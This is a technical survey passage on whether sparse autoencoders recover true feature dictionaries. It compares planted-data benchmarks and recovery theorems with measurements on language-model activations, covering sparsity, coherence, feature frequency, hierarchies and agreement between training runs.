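If an autoencoder fails on data that a recovery theorem covers, the problem is the training method. The data itself may be too hard if no theorem covers it and no other method succeeds on the same samples.

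### Scoring recovery

The simplest score uses each true atom's largest cosine similarity with any decoder column. Researchers report the average of these values, or the fraction of atoms above a threshold such as 0.8. That threshold is lenient, since a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a distance of 0.63 between atom and column. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) also averages cosines, but it is stricter in that each column can be matched to only one atom. It uses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

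F1 measures whether a hidden unit is active on the right samples. Suppose an atom is active in 100 samples and its matched unit in 120, with 90 in common. Precision is 90/120 = 0.75, recall is 90/100 = 0.9, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.82.

Training instead reduces the reconstruction error, usually reported as explained variance, which is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the data. Take two perpendicular atoms with coefficients of 1. Each appears alone in 30% of samples, and both appear in the other 40%. An autoencoder with two columns may use only one per sample:

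| Decoder columns | Average squared error | Best cosine with a₁ | Best cosine with a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ and a₂ | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| a₁ and (1, 1)/√2 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.71 |

The true dictionary has the highest error of the three, because it loses a whole atom whenever both are active.

### Three planted data sets

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses random, strongly overcomplete dictionaries and independent atoms. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies the effect of a wrong sparsity setting on perpendicular atoms. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a larger benchmark, adds correlations and hierarchies.

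| Data | n | m | Average active atoms | Nonzero coefficients | Decoder columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sanity Checks* | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | Log-normal | 3,200 |
| *Sparse but Wrong* | 100 | 50 | 11 | Gaussian, negatives set to 0 | 50 |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 768 | 16,384 | 34 | Gaussian, negatives set to 0 | 4,096 |

The coefficients are never negative, which rules out all the recovery theorems that rely on random signs.

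### Equal and unequal frequencies

Korznikov and colleagues gave every autoencoder the correct number of columns and the correct average sparsity. They compared TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders. BatchTopK applies TopK's limit to a whole batch, so k is only an average. JumpReLU removes values below a learned threshold. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested subsets of the columns, each of which must reconstruct the data by itself.

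When all atoms were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 atoms at a cosine above 0.8.

None of the recovery theorems covered so far applies to these data. There are 20 active atoms, but with n = 100, √n/ln n is about 2 and the looser scale n/ln m is about 12. The theorem for bias adaptation allows nonnegative coefficients, but it would need about 10⁴⁰ hidden units here. TopK succeeds, so the samples contain enough information for recovery, and the other three methods fail because of how they train. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on the number of active units in every sample allows fewer alternative solutions.

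By a rough calculation, a random dictionary with a good enough decoder could reconstruct these data well without containing any true atom, so 67% is unimpressive. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random columns typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with a given vector, so it captures about 12% of the vector's squared length. If 20 columns, chosen one after another, each captured 12% of what was left, together they would capture over 90% of the squared length.

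In a second test, the probability that an atom is active ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the others recovered 7% to 9%. They found almost only the most common atoms.

Finding the rest would reduce the reconstruction loss only slightly. Under this distribution, the most common 8% of atoms account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. Rare atoms also need many samples in theory. With constants set to 1, Ruetz and Schnass's bound for alternating minimization would require about 3 × 10¹⁷ samples per round for the rarest atom, or about 1.4 billion with the exponent they conjecture.

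### A wrong sparsity setting

Users must choose how many hidden units may be active, usually without knowing the true number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first tested this choice with five perpendicular atoms in 20 dimensions, two of them active on average. With the correct setting of 2, a BatchTopK autoencoder learned all five atoms. They then lowered the setting to 1.8 and started training from the true dictionary, so that any change had to come from training.

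Correlations between the atoms moved the columns away from them. When atom 1 tended to appear together with each of the others, the other four columns each gained a positive component along atom 1, and when it tended to appear without them, that component was negative. The columns did not mix when there were no correlations.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that with two perpendicular atoms and one active unit per sample, the lowest-error dictionary mixes the atoms if they ever appear together. Even independent atoms would then mix, but they did not in the experiment. The theorem's setting is probably too simple to explain the experiment fully, since BatchTopK can use more units on some samples than on others and learns a bias.

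The main test used 50 perpendicular atoms with randomly correlated activity:

| Active units allowed | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every column mixes several atoms |
| 11 (correct) | All atoms recovered |
| 18 | Many columns correct, others mixed |

With both limited to 5 active units, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the true dictionary had one of 4.88. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, which here would lead them to prefer the wrong dictionary.

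Sun, Qu and Wright's theorem covers perpendicular atoms at this density but requires independent Gaussian coefficients, so no recovery theorem applies to these data either. Training still succeeded at the correct setting, so the failure at 5 comes from the objective, which rewards mixing, and a better optimizer would not fix it.

Many columns also stayed wrong when the setting started too low, at 2, and rose to 11 during training, but the autoencoder still learned the correct atoms when the setting fell gradually from 20 to 11.

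Users can detect the mixing without knowing the atoms, because decoder columns that share components are less perpendicular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore computed the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder columns, which was lowest at the true value of 11. The minimum stayed at roughly the same place when they put the 50 atoms in 40 dimensions, which made the dictionary overcomplete.

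### Overlapping, correlated and nested atoms

The data in *SynthSAEBench* are meant to resemble language-model activations more closely. The atoms are random directions, and the absolute cosine between an atom and the one most similar to it averages about 0.15. Some atoms are active far more often than others. Two-thirds of all atoms belong to trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Weak random correlations add further dependence.

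Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder on 200 million samples each, with settings from 15 to 45 active units. The Matryoshka autoencoder had the best MCC and a peak F1 of about 0.88, although it reconstructed the data poorly. They also trained a linear classifier for each of the 4,096 most common atoms, using labels for when the atom was active. These classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.974, so a linear readout can detect the atoms much more reliably than the autoencoders did.

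*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds controls to this benchmark, including random weights, a shuffled decoder and a perfect autoencoder built from the true atoms. The shuffled decoder shows why MCC is not enough by itself. Shuffling assigns the decoder's columns to the wrong hidden units, but MCC stays the same because the set of columns is unchanged.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the properties of the data separately:

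- **Overlap:** Fewer dimensions made the atoms overlap more and lowered the explained variance of most autoencoders.
- **Correlation:** Stronger correlations raised explained variance for most types and slightly lowered F1, with no clear effect on MCC.
- **Coefficient spread:** More variable coefficients improved MCC but lowered F1, because weak activity is hard to distinguish from interference.

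The Matching Pursuit autoencoder, which uses a classical sparse decoder, was the exception to the first pattern. It picks the column with the largest inner product with the sample, subtracts that column's contribution, and repeats with the remainder. As overlap increased, its explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell, because the better decoder used the overlaps to fit the samples with the wrong columns. Full decoding had hurt MOD in a similar way in Christie and colleagues' tests.

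Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on the same benchmark, with 20 and 100 active units:

| Type | Explained variance, 20 units | Average maximum cosine, 20 units | Explained variance, 100 units | Average maximum cosine, 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

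All four recovered the atoms better with 100 units than with 20, even though 20 is closer to the true average of 34. This fits the finding that setting the number too low does more harm than setting it too high.

This ranking contradicts the benchmark's original results, in which Matryoshka was best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had tuned JumpReLU for synthetic data, changed the Matryoshka loss to revive inactive units, and not tested plain TopK. Differences in training may therefore matter as much as the type of autoencoder.

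Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the autoencoders and their training are the bottleneck, since the data are sparse mixtures of fixed directions. But no recovery theorem covers these data. For example, the theorem for bias adaptation requires that any two atoms rarely appear together, whereas here a child atom never appears without its parent. Dorrell's conditions imply that even perfect training on the ℓ₁-penalized objective would miss some of these nested atoms.

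### Fewer columns than atoms

The benchmark's autoencoders have one column for every four atoms, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect language models to have more features than any autoencoder has columns. Autoencoders this small can't recover every atom, but their dictionaries might still contain the most common ones.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a result of this kind. Let w be the number of columns, pᵢ the probability that atom i is active, and T(w) the sum of these probabilities over all atoms except the w most common. The dictionary then contains a close match for every atom with

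pᵢ ≥ C·T(w),

where C is a constant that does not depend on w or m. Merging two atoms into one column would save space, but the column would fit poorly whenever only one of the two is active. For common atoms, this costs more than ignoring the rare ones.

The theorem assumes that every sample has exactly k active atoms, that no atom always accompanies another, and that both dictionaries satisfy the lower RIP bound. The learned dictionary must also use the correct k and have a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. The theorem does not show that training finds such a dictionary.

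The number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered can be small. If pᵢ falls as 1/i², that number is of order √w, or about 64 for 4,096 columns with the constant set to 1. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction of atoms in simulations. The value of k mattered but did not have to be exact.

For *SynthSAEBench*, the bound guarantees nothing if C is at least 1. The 12,288 atoms beyond the first 4,096 each have a nominal probability of at least 0.0005, so T(4,096) is at least 6, while no atom has a probability above 0.4. (A second version of the theorem allows parents and children, but only in families of three.)

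Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with only 25 columns on their 50-atom data, a case outside the bound. Here T(25) is about 3.4, and the most common atom has a probability of 0.345. The columns were cleanest when the setting matched the average number of active atoms among the 25 most common (7.6), but even then they contained components of the rarer atoms.

### The missing classical baseline

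Neither Korznikov and colleagues nor Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran K-SVD, alternating minimization, ER-SpUD or SPORADIC on their planted data. The Matching Pursuit autoencoder is the closest to these algorithms, but it borrows only the decoder and still learns its dictionary by gradient descent.

Nelson and colleagues argue that classical methods do not scale to the millions or billions of samples that researchers use for language models. This objection is weaker for a planted dictionary with 3,200 atoms in 100 dimensions. ER-SpUD and SPORADIC would be poor choices there, since ER-SpUD cannot handle overcomplete dictionaries and SPORADIC's theorem requires random signs. Testing K-SVD or MOD would be more informative. If either used the same samples to recover the rare atoms that TopK missed, the autoencoder would be responsible for missing them. If neither did, the data might contain too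 few examples of those atoms.

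## Whether language-model activations meet the assumptions

Researchers can check each assumption directly on planted data because they know the atoms. They don't know the atoms of a language model, or even whether its activations are sparse mixtures of fixed directions. Most measurements therefore substitute a trained sparse autoencoder's decoder columns for the atoms and its hidden values for the coefficients. This is risky because, as the planted tests showed, an autoencoder can reconstruct its data well with the wrong columns.

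### Sparsity

Users set the number of active units before training, so the published values are not measurements. Peng and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They allowed 32 active units in dictionaries of up to 4,096 columns, 64 in larger ones of up to 32,768, and 128 in those of 65,536 and 131,072. Nelson and colleagues allowed 40 for Pythia-160M. The table compares these settings with three limits from the theorems, with constants set to 1 and m equal to the largest dictionary size for each model.

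| Model | n | Active units | √n/ln n | √n | n/ln m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 40 | 4.2 | 28 | 92 |
| Gemini embedding | 3,072 | 32 to 128 | 6.9 | 55 | 261 |
| Nemotron embedding | 4,096 | 32 to 128 | 7.7 | 64 | 348 |

Every setting is several times √n/ln n, the limit for Arora and colleagues' clustering and for their thresholded update rule. The largest settings also exceed √n. All settings are below n/ln m, the scale of Ruetz and Schnass's local guarantee.

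The true number of active features could be higher or lower than the setting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed on planted data that a setting below the true number mixes correlated atoms, and Peng and colleagues saw signs of this in the Gemini model. As the dictionary grew, its best single unit for detecting words that begin with "a" got worse and then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries also had 128 active units, which suggests that 32 and 64 were too few. But the higher setting also reduced the share of columns in the 4,096-column dictionary that had a match in all the larger ones, from 73% to 59%.

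### Incoherence

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that an autoencoder trained on a reasoning model's activations satisfies both incoherence and sparsity, but the conditions are weak. Incoherence requires only that the largest cosine between columns be at most some μ below 1, which is true of any dictionary without duplicate columns, and sparsity requires k to be below c/μ for an unspecified constant c. The paper treats the learned columns as a reliable proxy for the true ones because the reconstruction error is low, but the planted tests give good reason to doubt that inference.

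A condition with explicit constants is much harder to meet. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) requires the largest inner product between columns to be below 1/(2k − 1), which is the basis pursuit bound in another form. For k = 64 this is 0.0079. By the Welch bound, any dictionary with at least 8,192 columns in 4,096 dimensions has an inner product of at least 0.011, so none can meet the condition. At these settings, a guarantee for decoding needs a condition like RIP instead.

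Nelson and colleagues measured an averaged version of RIP. For each sample, they took the 80 columns with the largest encoder values, twice the allowed 40, and computed the eigenvalues of the matrix of their inner products. The score is the average squared deviation of these eigenvalues from 1, the value they would all have if the columns were perpendicular. Random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 79/768, or 0.103. The TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M scored 0.183, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.048 between columns, compared with 0.036 for random ones, so columns that respond to the same sample are somewhat more aligned than chance. However, RIP depends on the worst combination of columns, which an average can hide.

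The score also depends on how the autoencoder was trained. In the version that allows negative values, Nelson and colleagues' RIP penalty lowered it from 0.183 to 0.114, while the reconstruction error rose only from 0.177 to 0.179. Two dictionaries with different coherence therefore fit the same activations about equally well. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that standard autoencoders tend to learn nearly perpendicular columns, whereas an autoencoder based on matching pursuit learned many closely aligned ones. Low coherence in a decoder may therefore come from the training method rather than from the model's features.

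Related features can also form clusters of similar directions. Among the columns that best detected prefixes starting with "a" in the Gemini model, the median cosine was 0.144 in the 32,768-column dictionary and 0.008 in the 131,072-column one. Peng and colleagues think that columns in the smaller dictionary each combine a specific prefix with the broader feature for "a", and that they separate when the dictionary has enough columns. The larger dictionary also had twice as many active units, so its size may not be the only cause of the lower cosine.

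A component shared by many atoms would raise coherence much further. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) simulates this case with 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions, mixing each atom's own random direction with one common direction. If the common direction gives two atoms an inner product of 0.5, the basis pursuit bound covers only signals with one active atom.

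Real activations often have a dominant direction too. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates, often only at certain tokens. The coefficients along this direction are far larger than the rest, but many theorems require all nonzero coefficients to have similar magnitudes.

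### Signs, and the subtraction of two samples

Most of the recovery theorems rely on random signs to cancel cross terms, but the hidden values of a standard sparse autoencoder are never negative. The restriction might be only a convention, because two opposite columns can represent a feature that takes both signs. When Nelson and colleagues allowed negative values, the reconstruction error fell from 0.447 to 0.318 on synthetic data with signed coefficients, but rose from 0.166 to 0.177 on Pythia-160M and from 0.217 to 0.235 on the vision model DINOv2. This suggests that most features in the real models don't take both signs, since negative values should otherwise have helped there too. However, earlier work had found that negative values do help on real models, and Nelson and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain the conflicting results.

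Barak and colleagues describe a simple way to make coefficients symmetric. Take two independent samples y = Ax and y′ = Ax′ and subtract them:

y − y′ = A(x − x′).

Subtracting one sample from another leaves the dictionary unchanged and cancels any constant offset in the activations. Swapping the two samples flips the sign of every entry of x − x′, so each entry is equally likely to be positive or negative.

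However, taking the difference of two samples nearly doubles the number of active atoms and doubles the noise variance. Peng and colleagues' settings of 32 to 128 active atoms would become about 64 to 256, all above √n for the Gemini model. An atom that is active in both samples can also end up with a coefficient close to zero, which violates the assumptions of several theorems.

Even then, symmetry of each coefficient on its own is not enough. The theorems also need products of different coefficients to average to zero. For atoms i and j,

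E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)] = 2E[xᵢxⱼ] − 2E[xᵢ]E[xⱼ] = 2 Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ).

This is zero only if the two coefficients are uncorrelated. Suppose a parent feature is active in 10% of samples, its child is active in 1% and only when the parent is, and all nonzero coefficients are 1. The covariance is 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009, so the product of the two coefficients averages 2 × 0.009 = 0.018 after subtraction. When both coefficients are nonzero in the difference, they have the same sign, because every sample that contains the child also contains the parent.

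Subtraction therefore solves the problem for independent features but not for correlated ones. Barak and colleagues use subtraction only to justify assuming that individual coefficients are symmetric, and they assume the condition on products separately. A few theorems, including the one for bias adaptation, avoid the problem by allowing nonnegative coefficients, but they require much sparser data or very wide networks.

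### Common and rare features

Many guarantees require all atoms to occur about equally often. With 131,072 columns and 128 active units per sample, the average unit is active in one sample out of 1,024, but some units are almost always active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recorded the frequency of the most active unit in each of a large collection of autoencoders, including ones trained on GPT-2 and OPT. The median of these frequencies was at least 99% for ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders, and about 60% for TopK. In the most extreme case, a JumpReLU autoencoder for a Pythia model, 10% of units were active more than 90% of the time.

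*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that these units reflect real structure rather than a flaw of training. The number of units active on more than 10% of tokens stabilizes within about 100,000 training steps. The most active of these units tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite columns. Dorrell attributes such pairs to data that vary along a single line. A nonnegative coefficient can move the reconstruction only one way along the line, so the autoencoder needs a column for each direction. Replacing the pair with one signed atom would remove the coherence between the two columns, but that atom would be active in nearly every sample, so its coefficient would not be sparse.

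Rare features are harder to measure because an autoencoder may never learn them. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) assumes that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)). With α = 0.5, the 10,000th feature would be a million times rarer than the first. Ruetz and Schnass allow unequal frequencies, but a million-fold difference multiplies the number of samples their bound requires by 10¹⁸, or by 10⁹ if their conjecture is right.

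The same paper describes another reason rare features may be missing. If a common feature fills a curved surface (a manifold) instead of a line, adding columns along the surface keeps reducing the loss. An autoencoder may then reduce its loss more by covering the surface more finely than by learning a rare feature. Many of its columns would represent pieces of one surface, and there would be no unique set of atoms for them to match.

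### Features that occur together

Peng and colleagues searched the largest Gemini dictionary for pairs of parent and child features, such as "Food" and "Potatoes". They required the parent to be active in at least about 70% of the samples that contain the child, and at least five times as often there as in the data overall. They found 114,762 such pairs, almost one per column. For c = 2, the bounded-moment condition of the clustering theorem allows the parent to be active at most four times as often in the child's samples as in the data overall, so every one of these pairs would violate it. If the parent is active in 1% of all samples, that ratio is at least about 70.

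The true features may be more strongly linked than the learned ones. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) analyzes an autoencoder with two columns for three perpendicular features and shows that merging two features into one column reduces the error when they occur together often enough. The merged features then no longer appear as a correlated pair. Dorrell's conditions also suggest this, since they prevent an optimal feature from being active only when another one is.

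Strict hierarchies raise a more basic problem for recovery. Suppose child b is active only when parent a is. Then for any λ ≥ 0,

xₐa + x_b b = (xₐ + λx_b)a + x_b(b − λa).

If b is the child's direction, a + 2b can also be written as 2a + 2(b − a/2). The second form uses the same number of active atoms and no negative coefficients, but it changes the child's direction to b − a/2. Each feature is still active in the same samples, but sparsity and nonnegativity cannot determine which child direction is correct. Peng and colleagues' theorem for hierarchies therefore guarantees recovery only of when the features are active, not of their directions.

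### Reconstruction error as noise

Several theorems tolerate noise that is random and independent of the signal. If the error that autoencoders leave met these conditions, its size might be harmless. Suppose 64 atoms with coefficients of ±1 produce a sample in 4,096 dimensions, and noise makes up 20% of the total variance. The signal has length about 8 and the noise about 4. If the noise is spread evenly over all directions, it changes the inner product with any one atom by only about 0.06.

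The usual scores can make the error look smaller than it is. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of the variance lies along the dominant direction. Outside that direction, they left 33% unexplained. Across the models, this share ranged from 12% to 33% with 64 active units.

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues fitted the error of autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B with a power law plus a constant, and could not identify where the constant comes from. It adds that researchers use "dark matter" for several different measures of unexplained activity, so their percentages are not comparable. It also notes that curved features alone do not prove that the error has a nonzero limit, because more columns can approximate a curve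 ever more closely.

The error is not independent noise, either. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation can predict much of it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B with ones trained only on clinical text. The specialized autoencoders left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. Part of the general autoencoders' error therefore probably consists of features they have not learned. Theorems that assume independent noise do not cover this kind of error, because the missing features appear in some contexts and not in others.

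### Agreement between training runs

If the activations determine a dictionary and training finds it, runs with different random starts should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with TopK autoencoders that saw the same data in the same order. They matched units between runs one-to-one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a unit as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is more lenient than the 0.8 used on planted data. On Pythia-160M, two runs with 32,768 units shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 units, the shared fraction was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the units in a run appeared in no other.

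Agreement was lower with more total or active units and higher with longer training. Autoencoders with an ℓ₁ penalty agreed more than TopK autoencoders. Some of the unshared units still had accurate descriptions, so one run can miss features that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training loss. If so, a true dictionary could exist even though training does not reliably find it.

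Delisle and Tan traced part of the disagreement to the dominant direction, v. For any unit vector u perpendicular to v, the columns (v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2, with equal coefficients, add up to a multiple of v. TopK does not determine which u is used, or whether a single column along v is used instead, so each run builds v differently. Each dictionary used 38 to 106 columns to build v, and at most 2.6% of them had a match in another run.

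These columns strongly affect the model's predictions. In five of the ten models, an average of 43 to 48 of the 50 columns whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run. An ℓ₁ penalty discourages such combinations, because the coefficients of the two slanted columns add up to √2 times the coefficient of a single column along v. On GPT-2, adding the penalty to TopK raised the share of the top 50 columns with a match from 6% to 95%. Removing the dominant direction before training raised it to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. But agreement over the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so most of the disagreement has other causes.

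Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the columns that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other columns mainly respond to rare surface patterns in the text and have little effect individually, but together they span similar subspaces in different runs. In the paper's synthetic example, where the true features are confined to a low-dimensional subspace, training recovers the subspace but not the individual directions. This resembles the rotation problem with Gaussian coefficients. If the same thing explains the results on real activations, a better optimizer would not make the unstable columns agree across runs.

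### Networks with random weights

Good scores do not show that an autoencoder has found features the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In many settings, the autoencoders had similar reconstruction scores on both kinds of model, and a language model could describe their units about equally well. A control that replaced each token's input with fresh random noise scored near chance on the descriptions.

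Trained and random models did differ on one measure, the range of tokens that units responded to. In later layers, this range was wider in trained models, while units in random models still responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues suggest either that text is already a sparse mixture of features and a random network preserves this structure, or that random networks themselves make activations sparser.

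If a random network preserves a dictionary already present in its input, an autoencoder could still recover that dictionary correctly. But its atoms would describe the text rather than anything the model had learned, so a recoverable dictionary may not be useful for understanding the model.

### Features that persist across sizes and data sets

Peng and colleagues make the strongest case for a recoverable dictionary. They assume that every activation is exactly a sparse, nonnegative mixture of fixed atoms, and that the dictionary satisfies the lower half of RIP at sparsity 2k. They prove in their first theorem that if the coefficients are varied enough, no other dictionary of this kind with the same m and k fits all the activations exactly. No dictionary with fewer active atoms per sample fits them exactly either, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2k active atoms for some samples.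 The coefficients are varied enough if every set of k atoms occurs together, with many different coefficient values. For m = 131,072 and k = 128, there are about 10⁴³⁹ such sets, far more than any collection of texts could contain.

Their recovery theorem is more realistic. It guarantees close matches for the most common atoms even in a dictionary with too few columns. In the proof, for most sets of k active atoms, a dictionary with low error must use a fixed set of its own columns that spans nearly the same subspace as those atoms. Intersecting the subspaces that contain a given atom then leaves a single column. SPORADIC also finds atoms by intersecting subspaces, but it computes the subspaces from the data, whereas this theorem uses them only in its proof.

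The theorem predicts that dictionaries of different sizes, or from different data, will share their most common features, and the experiments are consistent with this. In dictionaries with 4,096 columns, 72.6% of the Gemini columns and 69.4% of the Nemotron columns had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries, again at a cosine of 0.7. For the 32,768-column dictionaries, the figures were 48.5% and 38.9%. At most sizes, common features were much more likely to persist than rare ones.

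To test the effect of the data, they trained dictionaries with 16,384 columns on different collections of texts, including one pair split by whether the source used Wikipedia. Between 26% and 59% of the columns matched across collections. For principal components, the directions of greatest variance, at most 15% matched, and typically about 1%. This is a weak baseline, because principal components with similar variances can rotate freely when the data change slightly. Directions from k-means clustering or from autoencoders trained on a random network would have been a stronger baseline.

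Dorrell found that real autoencoders met the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data, but violated them more on data sets less similar to it. Peng and colleagues tested only embeddings of whole texts, and they describe the residual stream as a natural next step. The residual stream is the running vector that a transformer's layers read from and add to, and it is where Delisle and Tan found massive activations.

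The recovery theorem is also hard to refute with such experiments. Its constant is unknown and it may guarantee recovery of only a few atoms, so much lower persistence would have been compatible with it. It applies only to near-optimal dictionaries and gives no algorithm for finding one. In Peng and colleagues' comparison of two random seeds on the Gemini model, 91.8% of columns matched for dictionaries with 512 columns, 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768. The unmatched columns in the largest pair may stand for atoms too rare for the theorem to cover, or training may have stopped short of a near-optimal dictionary. Nobody can tell which without knowing the lowest possible loss.
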